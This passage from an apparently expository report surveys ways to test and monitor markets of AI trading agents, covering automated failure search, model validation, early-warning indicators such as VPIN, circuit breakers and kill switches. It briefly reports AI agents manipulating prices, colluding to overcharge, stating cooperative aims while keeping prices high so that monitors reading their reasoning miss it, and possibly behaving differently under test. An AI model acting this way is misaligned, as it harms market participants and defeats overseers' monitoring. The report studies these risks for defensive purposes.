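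| An aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another | Too little time remained to respond |
| One aircraft was between two others | Moving away from one brought it closer to the other |
| Three aircraft all received conflicting messages | They all followed the same climb rate and gained no vertical separation |

The last pattern is the closest to an interaction failure. ACAS X systems coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, one may be told to climb by one system and to descend by another. It normally stays level while the others pass above and below. In these encounters, however, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so all three stayed level. Each system followed its rules, and a test with two aircraft could not have produced the problem.

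The ACAS X developers knew about this flaw before the search found it. But the algorithm reached it by looking for near-collisions, and its score included nothing about coordination messages. That is good evidence that this kind of search can find interaction failures.

It was also much faster than random sampling, which found no near-collisions in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

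In another experiment, they ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for sequences in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 sequences in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and 39 the other way round. ACAS X was safer overall, but its later alerts, which reduce unnecessary warnings, sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

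This comparison would suit AI trading systems that change every month. A firm could run the same simulated market with the old and new versions of its agent and search for events that cause a crash only with the new one. It would then find the dangers the update added without having to sort through those that already existed.

### Looking for many different mistakes

An algorithm that seeks the most likely failure may keep returning versions of the same one. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) designed MADRID, a search meant to produce a varied collection of failures. They tested it on TiZero, an AI system that had learned to play simulated football over 45 days of training. Ten TiZero agents each control one player, and the game's own software controls the goalkeeper.

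MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and searches for the situation that is worst for TiZero when the ball is in each area. It starts with random positions for the players and the ball. It then picks a stored situation, moves the players and the ball slightly, and lets the agents play on for up to 128 steps. If the new situation is worse for TiZero than the one stored for that area, MADRID replaces the stored one.

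The researchers measured "worse" by regret, the difference between what another team achieves from a position and what TiZero achieves from it, with TiZero as the opponent both times. They didn't just count the goals TiZero concedes, because some positions are hopeless for any team. A goal scored counts as 1 and a goal conceded as −1. Suppose the other team scores in three of four attempts and nobody scores in the fourth, for an average of 0.75. TiZero concedes once in four attempts and otherwise draws, for an average of −0.25. The regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1, which shows that the position was good but TiZero played it badly.

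The 51 comparison teams were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. The search found positions in which weaker teams did better than TiZero. In some, TiZero's players attacked badly near the opponent's goal or misjudged the offside rule. In others they scored own goals, which few people would have written a test for in an expert team.

Regret would be useful in markets too. Prices should fall after very bad news, so searching only for large falls would mostly turn up cases of very bad news. A search for regret would compare the agents' market with an alternative, such as one where the agents traded more slowly, and look for cases where the alternative did much better. A regulator or a firm could do something about these failures.

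MADRID provides limited evidence about interaction failures. Ten agents have to cooperate, but a missed shot or an own goal may be one player's mistake. The search also ignores how likely a position is, so some of the situations it stores might never arise in a match. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, describes the framework as adaptable to other domains, but football is far simpler than a market because its rules do not change and everyone can recognise a goal.

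### Searching a market of AI agents

The program that refined fake news to fool a trading agent and the trading algorithm that learned to manipulate prices were both, in a sense, automated searches. But the program tested only a single agent for weaknesses, and the algorithm was trained to maximize profit, which may not lead to the events that damage a market most.

A search for market failures could combine parts of adaptive stress testing and MADRID. The algorithm would choose disturbances such as news items, data delays or a supplier outage. The agents would react freely, and the algorithm would receive a high score when the price moved much further than the news justified. It could store the worst case for each type of trigger to give the tester a range of failures.

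Cost is one obstacle. Each two-aircraft search for ACAS X involved 2,000 attempts of up to 50 steps, or up to 100,000 steps in total. If twenty language-model agents had to reply at every step, a search of that size could need two million replies. At half a cent per reply, that would cost $10,000, and repeating the search from 100 starting points would cost $1 million. A tester could save money by searching with simple rule-following agents first and replaying only the worst sequences with the language models, at the risk of missing failures that only language models produce.

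Randomness causes a subtler problem. Adaptive stress testing assumes that the same starting numbers always produce the same result, so the algorithm can return to a promising moment and try something else. Language-model agents do not reliably repeat a decision, so a tester would have to run each sequence several times. Even then, a search that keeps the worst results will collect flukes. If a market has a 10% chance of crashing in each situation, and the tester runs each situation four times, all four runs will end in a crash in about one situation in 10,000. A search through 100,000 such situations would find about ten that seem certain to cause a crash. The tester should run the worst cases again from the start before trusting the results.

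Plausibility may be the hardest part to supply. Lee and colleagues could estimate how often pilots turn or climb from a large body of radar data. Nobody has comparable data on how often a false story reaches most of the AI agents in a market. The tester would have to guess, and the crash the algorithm picks as most likely could change with the guess. It would be safer to report the most likely route to failure under each of several guesses, and to give priority to any route that appeared under all of them.

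### What a search can miss

Automated search can find a failure without anyone having to think of the sequence that leads to it. This addresses much of the criticism that the author of a predefined scenario must already have thought of the failure. But the author still decides what can happen in the simulator. In the ACAS X tests, sensors made no errors and every pilot followed the advice, five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one. The search therefore could not have found a collision caused by a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignored the system.

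The simulator may also allow situations that could not occur in reality. In one near-collision, the researchers could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. Rewarding an algorithm for failure does not steer it away from such cases, so people still have to review the results.

The tester must also define failure. This is easy for aircraft but harder for markets, where a 10% fall may be a panic or a sensible response to bad news. A search that rewarded large falls would have missed the learning traders that colluded, because their market stayed calm while they overcharged everyone else. To find them, the tester would have had to suspect collusion and define unusually high profits as a failure.

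Within those limits, success depends on whether the algorithm can measure its progress towards a failure. Suppose a market crashes only when twenty on-off settings are in one particular combination out of about a million. If each correct setting makes the price fall a little further, an algorithm can change the settings one at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the crash after at most twenty changes. If the price doesn't fall until all twenty are correct, the algorithm can only try combinations one by one, which would take about half a million attempts on average.

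A search that finds no failures is therefore only weak evidence that none exist. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the algorithm found no near-collision, and Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the algorithm missed it. Unlike a batch of random runs without failures, an unsuccessful search puts no upper bound on the failure rate. A tester who can do both should use the search to find failures and the random runs to estimate how common they are.

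A search that finds a failure is much more useful than one that doesn't, because it produces a sequence of events that people can replay and check. Sometimes they can confirm the failure without trusting the rest of the simulator. For example, the rules of ACAS X were enough to show that three aircraft could all receive conflicting messages and do the same thing, even if the simulator represented the pilots crudely.

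## How to check a simulation of a failure that has never happened

Testers could check the three-aircraft flaw in ACAS X against the system's own rules. A simulated market crash usually depends on how traders would behave in conditions nobody has seen, so testers have no rules to check it against and no similar past crash to compare it with. They still have to decide how far to believe the simulation. Validation helps them decide by checking whether the model is close enough to the real system for the way people use it.

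### Why a good fit is not proof

Geologists have a similar problem when they predict how water will move around buried nuclear waste. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can prove such a model true, because something outside the model can always affect the outcome. Failed predictions show that something in the model is wrong, but successful ones don't prove it right, because a different model might have made the same predictions for different reasons. They thought this was probably true of many economic and AI models too.

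They also warn that two errors in a model can cancel out. Suppose ten funds sell in a crisis and each sale lowers the price by 0.5%, for a total fall of 5%. A model with 20 sales that each lower the price by 0.25% gives the same fall. If a regulator used this model to test a limit of ten sales, the fall would seem to halve, but the limit would change nothing in the real market, where there were only ten sales to begin with.

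What remains possible is partial confirmation. According to Oreskes and colleagues, a model becomes more probable as it matches more observations of more kinds. How much a match should count depends on how often a wrong model would produce it too:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance that a right model passes ÷ chance that a wrong model passes)

If a model is equally likely to be right or wrong before a check, and right models pass 90% of the time, passing raises the probability that the model is right to only 53% when wrong models pass 80% of the time. The probability rises to 90% when wrong models pass 10% of the time.

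### Two models that differ only in a crisis

Some checks cannot show which of two models is more likely to be right. Imagine a market in which bad news has not lowered the price by more than 4% in a day for five years. In model A, funds that bought shares with borrowed money sell once the price has fallen 5% in a day, and their sales lower it by another 9%. In model B, which is otherwise the same, the funds keep their shares. Both models fit the five-year record equally well because bad news never lowered the price enough to trigger the sales in model A.

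| Fall caused by news | Total fall in model A | Total fall in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 6% | 15% | 6% |

Both models match every day of the record equally well, because the rule on which they differ was never triggered. Modellers call this equifinality. Another ten calm years of prices would not make either model more likely to be right. Reading the funds' loan agreements might settle the question quickly, if they require a sale after a 5% fall.

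Published models can also produce realistic results with very different settings. In *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, Platt and Gebbie (2016) used two search methods to fit ten settings of a market model to 2,300 one-minute prices of a Johannesburg share. Each method's best fit produced prices with a realistic average and spread, but trend-following traders responded to a price change about 17 times as strongly in one fit as in the other. When the searches were repeated, only one of the ten settings came out about the same each time.

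*Alleviating Non-identifiability* (2024) warns that what-if tests are less trustworthy when a modeller picks one of several equally good fits at random. It would be safer to run the imagined crisis under all of them and report the range of results.

### Matching familiar patterns and past crises

The most common check compares simulated prices with statistical patterns that appear in nearly all markets, known as stylised facts. Extreme price changes, for example, happen more often than a bell curve would predict, and volatile days tend to occur in clusters. A model that cannot produce these patterns is probably wrong. But Platt (2019) points out in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* that a very large number of models can produce them, with widely differing rules of behaviour.

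A past crisis is harder to match, so a match is stronger evidence for the model. *Cascading Failures in Bi-partite Graphs* (2012) simulated the spread of bank failures after 2008. In a run where commercial property loans lost 40% of their value, the model identified half of the American banks that actually failed and wrongly flagged 6% of those that survived. If 50 banks out of 1,000 fail, a model with those rates would correctly flag 25 and wrongly flag 57. The rates also come from one particular combination of settings, so they show how well the model can fit this crisis, not how well it would have predicted it.

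A stricter test is to fix all the settings using other data before simulating the crisis. Oreskes and colleagues observe that in practice the results usually match the withheld data poorly and the modeller adjusts the model until it fits, which makes those data part of the calibration. They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models with later events and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Several modellers had used records too short to cover the full range of natural conditions, much like the five calm years in the example.

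*EvoMarket* (2026) points out that replaying historical data tests only the rules and behaviour that existed at the time. No past crisis involved a market full of AI agents, so even a simulation that genuinely reproduces a past crisis has not been tested on such a market.

### Testing the parts, and trying them on a small scale

Testers can also examine each agent separately. That would be enough to choose between models A and B, but some agents behave differently in a group. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) repeated a laboratory experiment in which six participants forecast an asset's price for 50 periods. Higher forecasts raise the price. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60, the asset's actual value, every time. But when one Gemini agent joined five Qwen3-14B agents, which tend to create bubbles, it began to follow the trend and made the price swings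 larger.

The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of the models had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, yet bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs. Nobody could have worked out that figure from tests of each model alone.

A firm could run a small live trial with real counterparties, giving its agent a little money and checking whether it places the same orders as in the simulation. But the trial would reveal little about feedback. Suppose k, the strength of feedback in the earlier formula, grows in proportion to the agents' share of the market. If agents with half of the market would multiply shocks by 5, k is 0.8 at that share and 0.016 when they have 1% of the market. Price moves in a trial with 1% of the market would then be 1.6% larger than usual. If agents with half of the market would only double shocks, price moves in the same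 trial would be 1% larger. Ordinary daily variation would almost certainly hide the difference between these two cases. A larger trial would be more informative, but it might cause the failure that the firm is trying to anticipate.

### Other models and other assumptions

Researchers can check a model by comparing it with one built independently, and disagreement between the two is often more useful than agreement. The two leading fire-sale models of European banks used the same data but produced very different loss estimates, which showed that researchers needed to learn when and what banks sell. Agreement is less informative if the models share an assumption, such as the same formula for price impact. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, add that a match with an earlier model is only as convincing as the evidence for that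 model.

A modeller can also vary the assumptions within one model. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, did this while testing two marketplace rules in simulated hotel bookings, where a buyer's agent negotiated with a seller's agent. One rule blocked questions about the buyer's budget, and the other stopped sellers from forcing extras into the basic price. At first the rules seemed to raise the total benefit to buyer and seller by 87, 35 and 29 units with small, medium and large versions of one language model. But agents under the rules had also used a different format for making and choosing offers. When all the agents used the same format, the changes in total benefit were 7, −14 and 24 units.

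Zhu and Chang then replaced the language-model seller with simple programs. The rules lowered the total benefit when the program maximised its profit, and raised it when the program forced unwanted extras on buyers. The second program served as a control because it showed that the simulation could detect a benefit from the rules. Someone simulating a market could likewise plant a rule known to cause a crash and check that the crash appears.

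Varying assumptions shows which of them matter, but not which are true. It also covers only those the modeller has thought to vary.

### Do language models trade like people?

Many simulations use language models to stand in for people, with little evidence that the models do this well. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 such simulations of human behaviour. Fifteen were validated only by subjective judgements, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and some researchers asked another language model to judge. None of the studies varied the assumptions enough to show how reliable the results were, and most relied on a single run.

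Researchers also often checked the wrong thing. Testing a recommendation algorithm on simulated social media requires knowing how and when users react to one another, but researchers tended to check whether the agents' posts read like real ones.

Comparisons with human traders have given mixed results. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which language models usually kept prices near fair value. It compares markets of 20 copies of one model with 19 human markets run under the same conditions. The asset was always worth 14 units. The average price was typically about 21 units away from that value in the human markets, about 5 units away for GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models, and less than 1 unit away for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simulation that used Claude in place of people would have missed the human markets' bubbles almost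 completely.

Saxena and colleagues found more variety among 15 mostly newer models, five of which formed bubbles. Qwen3-14B's bubbles were fairly close to the human ones in frequency and height. But they formed in about 7 periods, compared with 16 for people, and took about 9 periods to lose half their height, compared with 3. The model might be an acceptable substitute for people in studies of how large bubbles get, but a poor one in studies of how fast they burst.

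Li, Wan and colleagues examined why agents change their trading style (*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, 2026). They gave 32 agents different combinations of four traits and had them trade five US shares at real 2024 prices. Every ten trading days, each agent chose whether to base its trades on companies' financial accounts or on price trends. Agents told to dislike losses behaved as theories of human investors predict with all four language models tested. Agents told to follow the majority did so with only one model, and agents told to chase the more profitable style did so with only one other model. Agents told to respond to mispricing did not do so reliably with any of the four.

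That makes 16 comparisons, and at the study's 5% threshold, about one would pass by chance even if the traits had no effect. The two isolated successes only just passed, so dislike of losses may be the only trait that worked. The study also compares the agents with theory rather than with records of real investors.

Instructions can even have the opposite of the intended effect. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, gave agents increasingly cautious descriptions of the investors they were to play. For five of the six kinds of agent, at least one step towards caution led to larger orders. In one case the average order rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of the agent's wealth.

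Language models can still improve a simulation when they make only some of its decisions. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) let a language model decide whether to buy or sell, and used fixed rules to set prices and amounts. Their market reproduced a real pattern that conventional agents had not, in which shares near their record high tend to earn lower returns afterwards.

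### When the real traders are AI models

Human markets are the wrong standard for checking a simulation if the real market will consist of AI agents. Li and colleagues mention the finding that markets of language models look "too rational" beside human ones. This excess rationality is a flaw in a simulation of people, but it may be accurate for a market in which firms use those models. A simulation of such a market should be judged by whether its agents resemble the ones firms deploy.

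That standard is hard to meet because small differences can change the result. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off only its reasoning. A tester would therefore need each firm's model version, settings, instructions, data and trading limits, and a realistic mix of firms. Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 are already of little use for this purpose because both models are several generations old.

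But a firm can put a copy of its own AI agent through a thousand imagined crashes, which nobody can do with a human trader. This works only if the agent does not behave differently when it suspects a test. The firm can check for such a difference in ordinary conditions by replaying situations from the agent's live records and comparing its orders in the replay with those it placed at the time.

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes checking a simulated market as a whole by putting real AI systems into it and seeing whether the ones that do best also have the largest market share in reality. A match would only test the simulation under normal conditions, so it might still get a failure wrong. The simulation also has to model people realistically as long as they can buy, sell or switch agents off.

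### Acting on a model that nobody has validated

A simulation may be useful even if nobody can show that it is accurate, because it can reveal a mechanism worth blocking. Oreskes and colleagues similarly think models are most useful for exploring what-if questions and challenging existing ideas. The simulated market in *CrashGym* (2026) is built for this kind of exploration rather than for maximum realism. An experimenter can switch on or off each channel that amplifies a crash, then compare the outcomes exactly.

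The argument is strong when people can confirm the mechanism outside the model and the remedy does little harm if the model is wrong. A regulator who saw the crash in model A could read the funds' loan agreements, find that they all required a sale after a 5% fall, and ask lenders to vary the threshold. If a crash would cost £1 billion, a change that cost £1 million a year would be worth making when it had more than a one-in-1,000 chance each year of preventing one. People might agree that the chance is that high without trusting the simulation's forecast of the fall.

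The argument is much weaker when the remedy could do damage. A trading pause helped stop the 2010 crash, but a similar pause seems to have worsened sterling's fall in 2016. In Zhu and Chang's market, the same rules could help or harm depending on how sellers behaved, so a designer would have to study real sellers before adopting the rules.

The argument also doesn't justify using an unvalidated model to declare a market safe. A regulator who happened to build model B would have seen no crash and would have had no reason to read the loan agreements.

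## Monitoring running systems instead of imagining scenarios

A regulator who cannot validate a model of a market can still watch the market itself. Real agents trade real money there, so the regulator doesn't have to ask whether a simulation resembles them. Some people conclude that detecting and containing unforeseeable failures is better than trying to predict them. Sarah Breeden moved towards this view in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said the question was now whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what AI models do, as well as whether firms can use them well.

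Monitoring running systems needs an early-warning indicator, a measurement that changes before the damage is done and stays steady the rest of the time. It also needs a way to stop the failure between the warning and the damage.

### One-sided trading before the 2010 crash

The best-known candidate is VPIN, short for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. Such people tend to trade in the same direction, so market makers may withdraw if trading becomes one-sided. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) reported that VPIN had risen in the hours and days before the crash of 6 May 2010.

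To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of periods of equal length. In each bucket, the analyst compares the volume that buyers started, Vᴮ, with the volume that sellers started, Vˢ:

VPIN = sum of |Vˢ − Vᴮ| over the last n buckets / (n × V),

where V is the size of a bucket. For the E-mini, the futures contract in which the crash began, V was 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of a day's trading, and n was 50. If buyers started 30,000 of a bucket's trades and sellers 10,000, the imbalance is 20,000 out of 40,000, or 0.5.

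The three economists used price changes to estimate whether buyers or sellers had started the trades. If the price rose during a minute, they counted all of that minute's volume as buying, and if it fell, as selling. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) introduced a second version of this method, which divides each minute's volume between buying and selling according to the size of the price change.

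In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) rebuilt both versions from a complete record of E-mini trades since January 2008. The original version rose that day, from below 0.40 in early trading to 0.53 just before the crash. But it had been higher on 26 earlier days, or 4.3% of the sample, and it reached its record only after the crash. The second version had been above its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. The readings also depend on where the first bucket begins, so they tried 400 starting points for the original version, and none produced a record high before the crash.

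They also found that VPIN rises automatically when trading speeds up. Suppose buyers start 21,000 trades in a hectic minute and sellers start 19,000. The true imbalance is 5%, but if the price rises, the original method counts all 40,000 as buying and reports 100%. In a slower market, a bucket covers many minutes, and some of the errors cancel out. If each minute has the same volume and is equally likely to count as buying or selling, the average imbalance depends only on the number of minutes:

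| Minutes needed to fill a bucket | Average imbalance when direction is random |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A bucket normally took about ten minutes to fill during regular trading hours. Around the crash, some filled in less than a minute, so the reading had to rise sharply regardless of what buyers and sellers were doing.

### Where the dispute stands

Andersen and Bondarenko compared VPIN with the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. The VIX explained 78% of the variation in the size of price moves over the next 50 buckets, about one trading day. The second version of VPIN explained 39% and the original 8%.

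*Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) used records of the best available prices to identify whether the buyer or the seller started each of over 99.95% of E-mini trades between 2006 and 2011. High VPIN readings calculated from these nearly exact data tended to come before calmer trading. The paper concluded that the second version predicts volatility only because its classification errors grow when volume and volatility are high.

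VPIN's inventors, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, rejected the criticism in a reply also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2012), which accused the critics of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate". They also argued that VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash, according to *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013). The critics calculated that when the crash began, VPIN was at the 98.5th percentile in the original version and the 94.7th in the second.

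Later work gives VPIN some support, but for a more modest purpose. *Microstructure in the Machine Age* (Easley, López de Prado and colleagues, 2019) used machine learning on five years of data from 87 futures contracts to predict whether six market features, such as volatility, would rise or fall over the next week. VPIN was the most useful predictor for five of the six, ahead of other measures including the VIX. This is a fair answer to the criticism that VPIN adds nothing to standard measures. It does not support the claim about 2010, because an indicator can help predict ordinary weekly changes without clearly warning of a crash.

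### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one trading day in 1,000 brings a crash, and an alarm catches 90% of crashes but also sounds on 5% of quiet days. In 100,000 days there are 100 crashes, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also sounds on 4,995 of the 99,900 quiet days. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

The next table keeps the 90% catch rate and varies the false alarms, in a year of 250 trading days.

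| Quiet days on which the alarm sounds | Alarms per year | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.7 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 47% |

Even if a system gives a false alarm on only one quiet day in 1,000, more than half of its alarms are false. With false alarms on 5% of quiet days, catching every crash would raise the share of correct alarms only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

VPIN's record looks much like the first row. An alarm set at the level the original version reached just before the crash would have sounded on 26 earlier days and then on 6 May, so one alarm in 27 would have been followed by a crash of that kind. This count may be too harsh, because the sample includes the 2008 financial crisis, when some warnings of turbulence were probably deserved. But VPIN's inventors once gave as an example a rule that would halt trading whenever the measure passed its 90th percentile.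 The second version passed that level on about 16% of days, or 40 days a year, according to Andersen and Bondarenko's figures.

Whether a poor alarm is useful depends on the response. Suppose a crash costs £1 billion and acting on a warning would halve the loss. If 1.8% of alarms are correct, acting on each one would save about £9 million on average. That justifies calling in extra staff or asking large firms about their orders, but probably not closing the market.

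A second indicator can make alarms more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, a crash will occur on about 24% of the days when both alarms sound. But indicators based on volume and price changes tend to be wrong on the same busy days, so combining them may not help much.

### Slower recovery before a sudden shift

Other researchers have looked for a warning that would work in many kinds of system. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described critical slowing down. A lake, climate or market that is close to certain kinds of tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A simple model shows how this would appear in data:

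next deviation from normal = a × current deviation + a random shock.

Disturbances fade quickly when a is small. As a approaches 1, they last longer and accumulate, so each observation resembles the previous one more closely. The variance of the deviations is 1/(1 − a²) times the variance of the shocks.

| a | Steps until half of a disturbance has faded | Variance, relative to that of the shocks |
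|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

A tester can estimate *a* without knowing what causes the feedback, which makes the method attractive for unforeseen failures. Under the earlier feedback formula, a market would also take longer to settle as *k* approaches 1.

But the toy market of ten programs would give no such warning. Because k is zero until the price falls to 98, the market recovers from small shocks just as fast at 98.1 as at 100.

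Testing the method only on past collapses can also make it look better than it is. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but occasionally collapsed by chance. When they selected the runs that had collapsed, many showed the supposed warning signs. A system that drifts far from normal by chance produces a run of similar, increasingly extreme readings, even if its ability to recover hasn't changed. A researcher who studies only famous crashes makes the same selection. To correct for this, researchers can also apply the indicator to quiet periods and count the false alarms.

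In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues tested the idea on three American share indices, one German and one British. They found no slowing down before major crashes over the past century, but variance did rise strongly. They suggest that growing shocks eventually caused the crashes, without the markets first losing their ability to recover. They therefore see rising variance as a possible warning, though it may give false alarms. It could also miss dangers like the synchronised selling in Kohli's simulation, which hardly changed annual volatility.

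Forecasts over several months avoid some of these problems because they do not have to predict the exact day. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* (2025), the BIS economists Iñaki Aldasoro, Peter Hördahl, Andreas Schrimpf and Sonya Zhu built measures of stress in the US markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. They forecast the full range of possible outcomes, including how bad the worst ones might be. Their best method had an error score up to 27% lower than a standard model that relied on past stress, with the largest gains three to twelve months ahead. Useful predictors included difficulty getting funding and overstretched investors.

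That is a real improvement, but it is measured against a simple alternative and does not show how many crises the method would catch. A supervisor could use such a forecast to raise buffers or choose the subject of the next stress test, but it would not help anyone decide whether to stop trading on a given afternoon.

### Watching AI agents across firms

Markets of AI agents have no history of crashes that could reveal a warning indicator, so monitors would have to watch for conditions that make a crash more likely. The obvious condition is similar behaviour across firms. A standard measure, which Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny devised for fund managers, takes the difference between the proportion of traders buying a given stock and the proportion buying across all stocks, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. If 16 of 20 firms buy a stock when half of all trades are purchases,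 the raw difference is 0.30. Chance would produce about 0.09, which leaves 0.21 as a sign of herding.

In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues found that no study had applied this measure, or the correlation of agents' positions, to live trading by AI agents, and that no study had recorded coordination across firms in a live market. Most of the evidence on whether agents herd or collude comes from simulations. Ren and colleagues suggest starting with public contests in which AI models trade real money on cryptocurrency markets, because outsiders can verify those trades.

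A firm's logs are not enough, since each firm sees only its own agents. Reading what agents write about their reasons is not enough either. The survey describes an experiment with pricing agents in which the most collusive model wrote that its aim was to cooperate, while the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level. A monitor looking for talk of collusion would have missed the second model.

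Firms are reluctant to show rivals their positions, but a regulator can learn a lot from totals. Suppose 20 firms each report a position, scaled so that its variance is 1. If the positions are unrelated, the variance of their total is 20. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is 20 + 20 × 19 × 0.5 = 210. The regulator could detect the difference without seeing any firm's position. Kohli proposes collecting such totals with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals a sum but not the numbers in it, and adding a little random noise for more privacy.

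His simulations also show that some measures predict later tail liquidation much better than others. An index based on agents' total trading, public share returns and an estimate of price impact explained 56% of the differences in later tail liquidation across simulated economies that he had not used to build it. The correlation between agents' views explained 12%. The market shares of the model providers explained none, so a regulator who tracked only which AI models firms used would have learned nothing about this danger. The index has not been tested in a real market, where the agents' rules may differ from the ones Kohli programmed.

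Positions can also look harmless until they change. In the toy market, monitoring would show ten inactive firms, and only the programs' selling limits would reveal the danger.

### How long a warning lasts

In *Effects of Limit Order Book Information Level on Market Stability Metrics*, Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) used their simulation of the E-mini market to compare five indicators of market stability, including VPIN. They ran it 2,000 times and varied how fast a large program sold. A crash became much more likely once the program aimed to make its sales more than about 4% of trading volume.

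The indicators that used the most detailed data predicted crashes best. One measured the gap between the average prices of waiting buy and sell orders, and another measured the same gap without orders from automated traders, which may vanish under stress. The best indicators also gave about a minute's warning before two real crashes, the one in 2010 and a smaller one in oil futures in 2012. Two crashes are too few to establish an error rate, and public data do not show which orders come from automated traders.

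In most simulated crashes, the indicators peaked in the last 30 seconds before the exchange paused trading. That leaves too little time for regulators to meet, but a computer could respond. The automatic response would have to be mild, such as slowing down large orders for a minute, so that frequent false alarms would be tolerable.

### Halting the market

A circuit breaker pauses trading after prices have moved by a set amount. American share markets, for example, stop for 15 minutes after a 7% fall. It works without a forecast or a theory of the cause, so it has few false alarms in the usual sense. But it acts late. López de Prado, promoting VPIN in 2010, said a circuit breaker "stops the infection after the infection is already widespread".

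A pause helps only if buyers return during it. Suppose the exchange in the toy market pauses trading at 95. After a shock of 2, three programs sell before the pause, and seven still hold their shares. If outside buyers then lift the price to 96, the cascade ends. If nobody buys, the cascade resumes and the price falls to 88, as before.

Traders may also act differently because they know a pause is possible. Suppose the seven remaining firms fear being unable to sell, so they raise their programs' limits to 96. When the price reaches 96, eight programs try to sell at once. The first sale triggers the pause, leaving seven sell orders waiting. Economists call this rush the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) derives it mathematically, with the chance of a pause rising as the price nears the level that triggers it.

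China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Shares hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Other bad news was also pushing prices down, so the rule may not have been the only cause. In the US, by contrast, a market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The first two US limits were much further apart, at 7% and 13%.

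AI agents might strengthen the magnet effect, since a learning agent could discover by trial and error that selling just before a halt is profitable. Evidence from humans can't show whether they would.

### Switching off the agents

Ren and colleagues note that EU rules have required investment firms since 2018 to have a kill switch that shuts down their own trading algorithms. In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for the Bank of England's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank, not as a proposed rule.

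Stopping only the faulty agents would be less disruptive, but that requires knowing which they are. In one benchmark that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%. That benchmark used teams of agents with full logs. A regulator dealing with agents from many firms would have less information and only seconds to act on it.

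Stopping every agent can make a price fall steeper, because some of them may be buying. Suppose human investors want to sell ten units, each of which lowers the price by 1, and AI agents would normally buy eight of them. The price falls by 2 if the agents are running, but by 10 if the regulator has just switched them off because of a fault elsewhere. In 2010, too, many firms stopped their systems for sensible reasons, which left some shares with almost no buyers.

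Such a switch has to be tested before the first emergency, so containment still requires scenarios. These scenarios are easier to write, though, because testers don't have to guess the cause. They could assume that every agent running on one popular model starts selling at 2:30 p.m. They would then find out who has the authority to use the switch, how long the last order takes to stop, whether all exchanges halt together, and what happens to firms whose trades are half finished. They should also rehearse the restart, since agents that all return at once could overload the market, as Amazon's servers overloaded the system that was reconnecting them in 2025.

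A fixed scenario cannot show whether traders would rush to sell before the switch halts trading. To find out, researchers could train agents in two copies of a simulated market, one with the switch and one without, and compare how they trade as prices approach the trigger. If agents sell earlier in the market with the switch, the designers could try a different trigger or a gradual limit on trading before anyone installs the switch in a real market.
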